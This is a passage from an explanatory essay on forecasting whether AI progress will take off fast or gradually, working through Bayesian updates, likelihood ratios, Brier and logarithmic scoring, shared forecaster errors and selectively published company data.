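A gradual takeoff is about twice as likely as a fast one, although both have four assumptions. The third outcome is more likely than either, at 0.55. To pass the consistency check, the first gradual assumption must have a probability of 0.85 (1 − 0.15), because it is true exactly when at least one of the fast scenario's assumptions is false. Someone who felt sure of bottlenecks and entered 0.95 would contradict their own estimates for the fast scenario.

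The assumption about experiments matters most. Raising its probability from 0.20 to 0.90 changes the odds from 6.6:1 in favour of a gradual takeoff to almost even. The range is wide because Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same companies' data. Doubts about whether AI will keep improving hardly change the comparison, so research on that question would add little here.

Both sides should therefore look for an observation about experiments. Suppose a company gives one team a fixed stock of chips and a growing number of automated researchers for six months. The observation would be an outside auditor's finding that the team's software improved faster each month. In this example, its probability is 0.5 if a fast takeoff is coming, 0.1 if a gradual one is, and 0.2 under the third outcome.

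The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Here it is 5 for fast over gradual (0.5/0.1). Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

0.15/0.30 × 5 = 2.5

A fast takeoff is now 2.5 times as likely as a gradual one. The probabilities become 35 percent for fast, 14 percent for gradual and 51 percent for neither. If the team's progress does not speed up, a fast takeoff falls to 10 percent and a gradual one rises to 34 percent, so the test can favor either scenario.

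### When both sides are surprised

An observation that was unlikely under one scenario can still strongly favour that scenario if it was much less likely under the rival. For example, METR's result had a probability of less than 4 percent under the most aggressive model that Lifland and colleagues used. If the probability was 4 percent under that model and 1 percent under a rival model of gradual takeoff (a figure invented for illustration), the likelihood ratio is 4 (0.04/0.01), so the odds shift by a factor of four towards the first model. If the rival was twice as likely beforehand, the first model is now twice as likely.

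The result should surprise both forecasters, but the rival more so, and both should suspect that a third model is better. Suppose each of their models had a 45 percent probability before the result, and an unknown alternative, under which the result had a 30 percent chance, had the remaining 10 percent. After the result, the first model's probability is 34 percent, the rival's is 9 percent and the alternative's is 57 percent. The first model is still four times as probable as the rival's, but the alternative is now more probable than either.

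The choice of scoring rule determines how much such a difference counts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The first model scores 0.92 (0.96²) and the rival 0.98 (0.99²), so they look almost equally bad. A logarithmic score puts them two bits apart (log₂ 4), which matches the change in the odds. The logarithmic score is more informative for rare events that could decide between scenarios, but it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

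A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so scoring works best with many short-term predictions, as in Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves. Each further result changes the odds by its full likelihood ratio only if it adds new evidence. If METR's estimate multiplies the odds by four, a news story about that estimate does not multiply them by four again, to sixteen.

A second measurement of the same quantity can add information. When Lifland and colleagues required their model to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 as well as the November figure, its predicted dates moved later. Together, the two measurements implied slower growth than in most of the runs that matched only the November figure.

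### Invented precision, shared blind spots and hidden data

In the worked example, the 15 percent chance of a fast takeoff looks more exact than the four guesses behind it. If each guess were 0.1 too high, the answer would be 8 percent, and if each were 0.1 too low, it would be 27 percent. A better summary would be "somewhere between 1 in 13 and 1 in 4", though that range covers only errors in the numbers, not a missing route or a badly chosen definition.

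Averaging many forecasts cancels errors only if the forecasters make different errors. Most takeoff forecasters know the same arguments and rely on data from the same few companies. Language models that extract or draft arguments could add another shared source of error. Sarma and colleagues disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose progress their report discusses, wrote most of its first draft. They say that people directed, checked and revised the work.

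Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law. The observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals became a target that chip companies worked to meet. A widely believed forecast of fast takeoff could similarly attract investment that speeds up AI progress, or prompt a pause that makes the forecast look wrong.

Missing data is the hardest problem to deal with, because the strongest evidence about the feedback loop is inside the companies. Before Anthropic redacted its report, METR secured the right to say whether the company had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can use such a table to identify the assumptions that the hidden evidence concerns and give them wider uncertainty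 ranges.

When a company chooses which figures to publish, the comparison should use the probability that it would publish such a figure in each scenario. Suppose a given measure is five times as likely to show rapid acceleration in a fast takeoff as in a gradual one. If the company can choose among many measures, it might find one that looks equally impressive 80 percent of the time in a fast takeoff and 60 percent of the time in a gradual one, which would lower the likelihood ratio from 5 to about 1.3. Fixing the indicators in advance, as Chan and colleagues propose, would take that choice away from the company.
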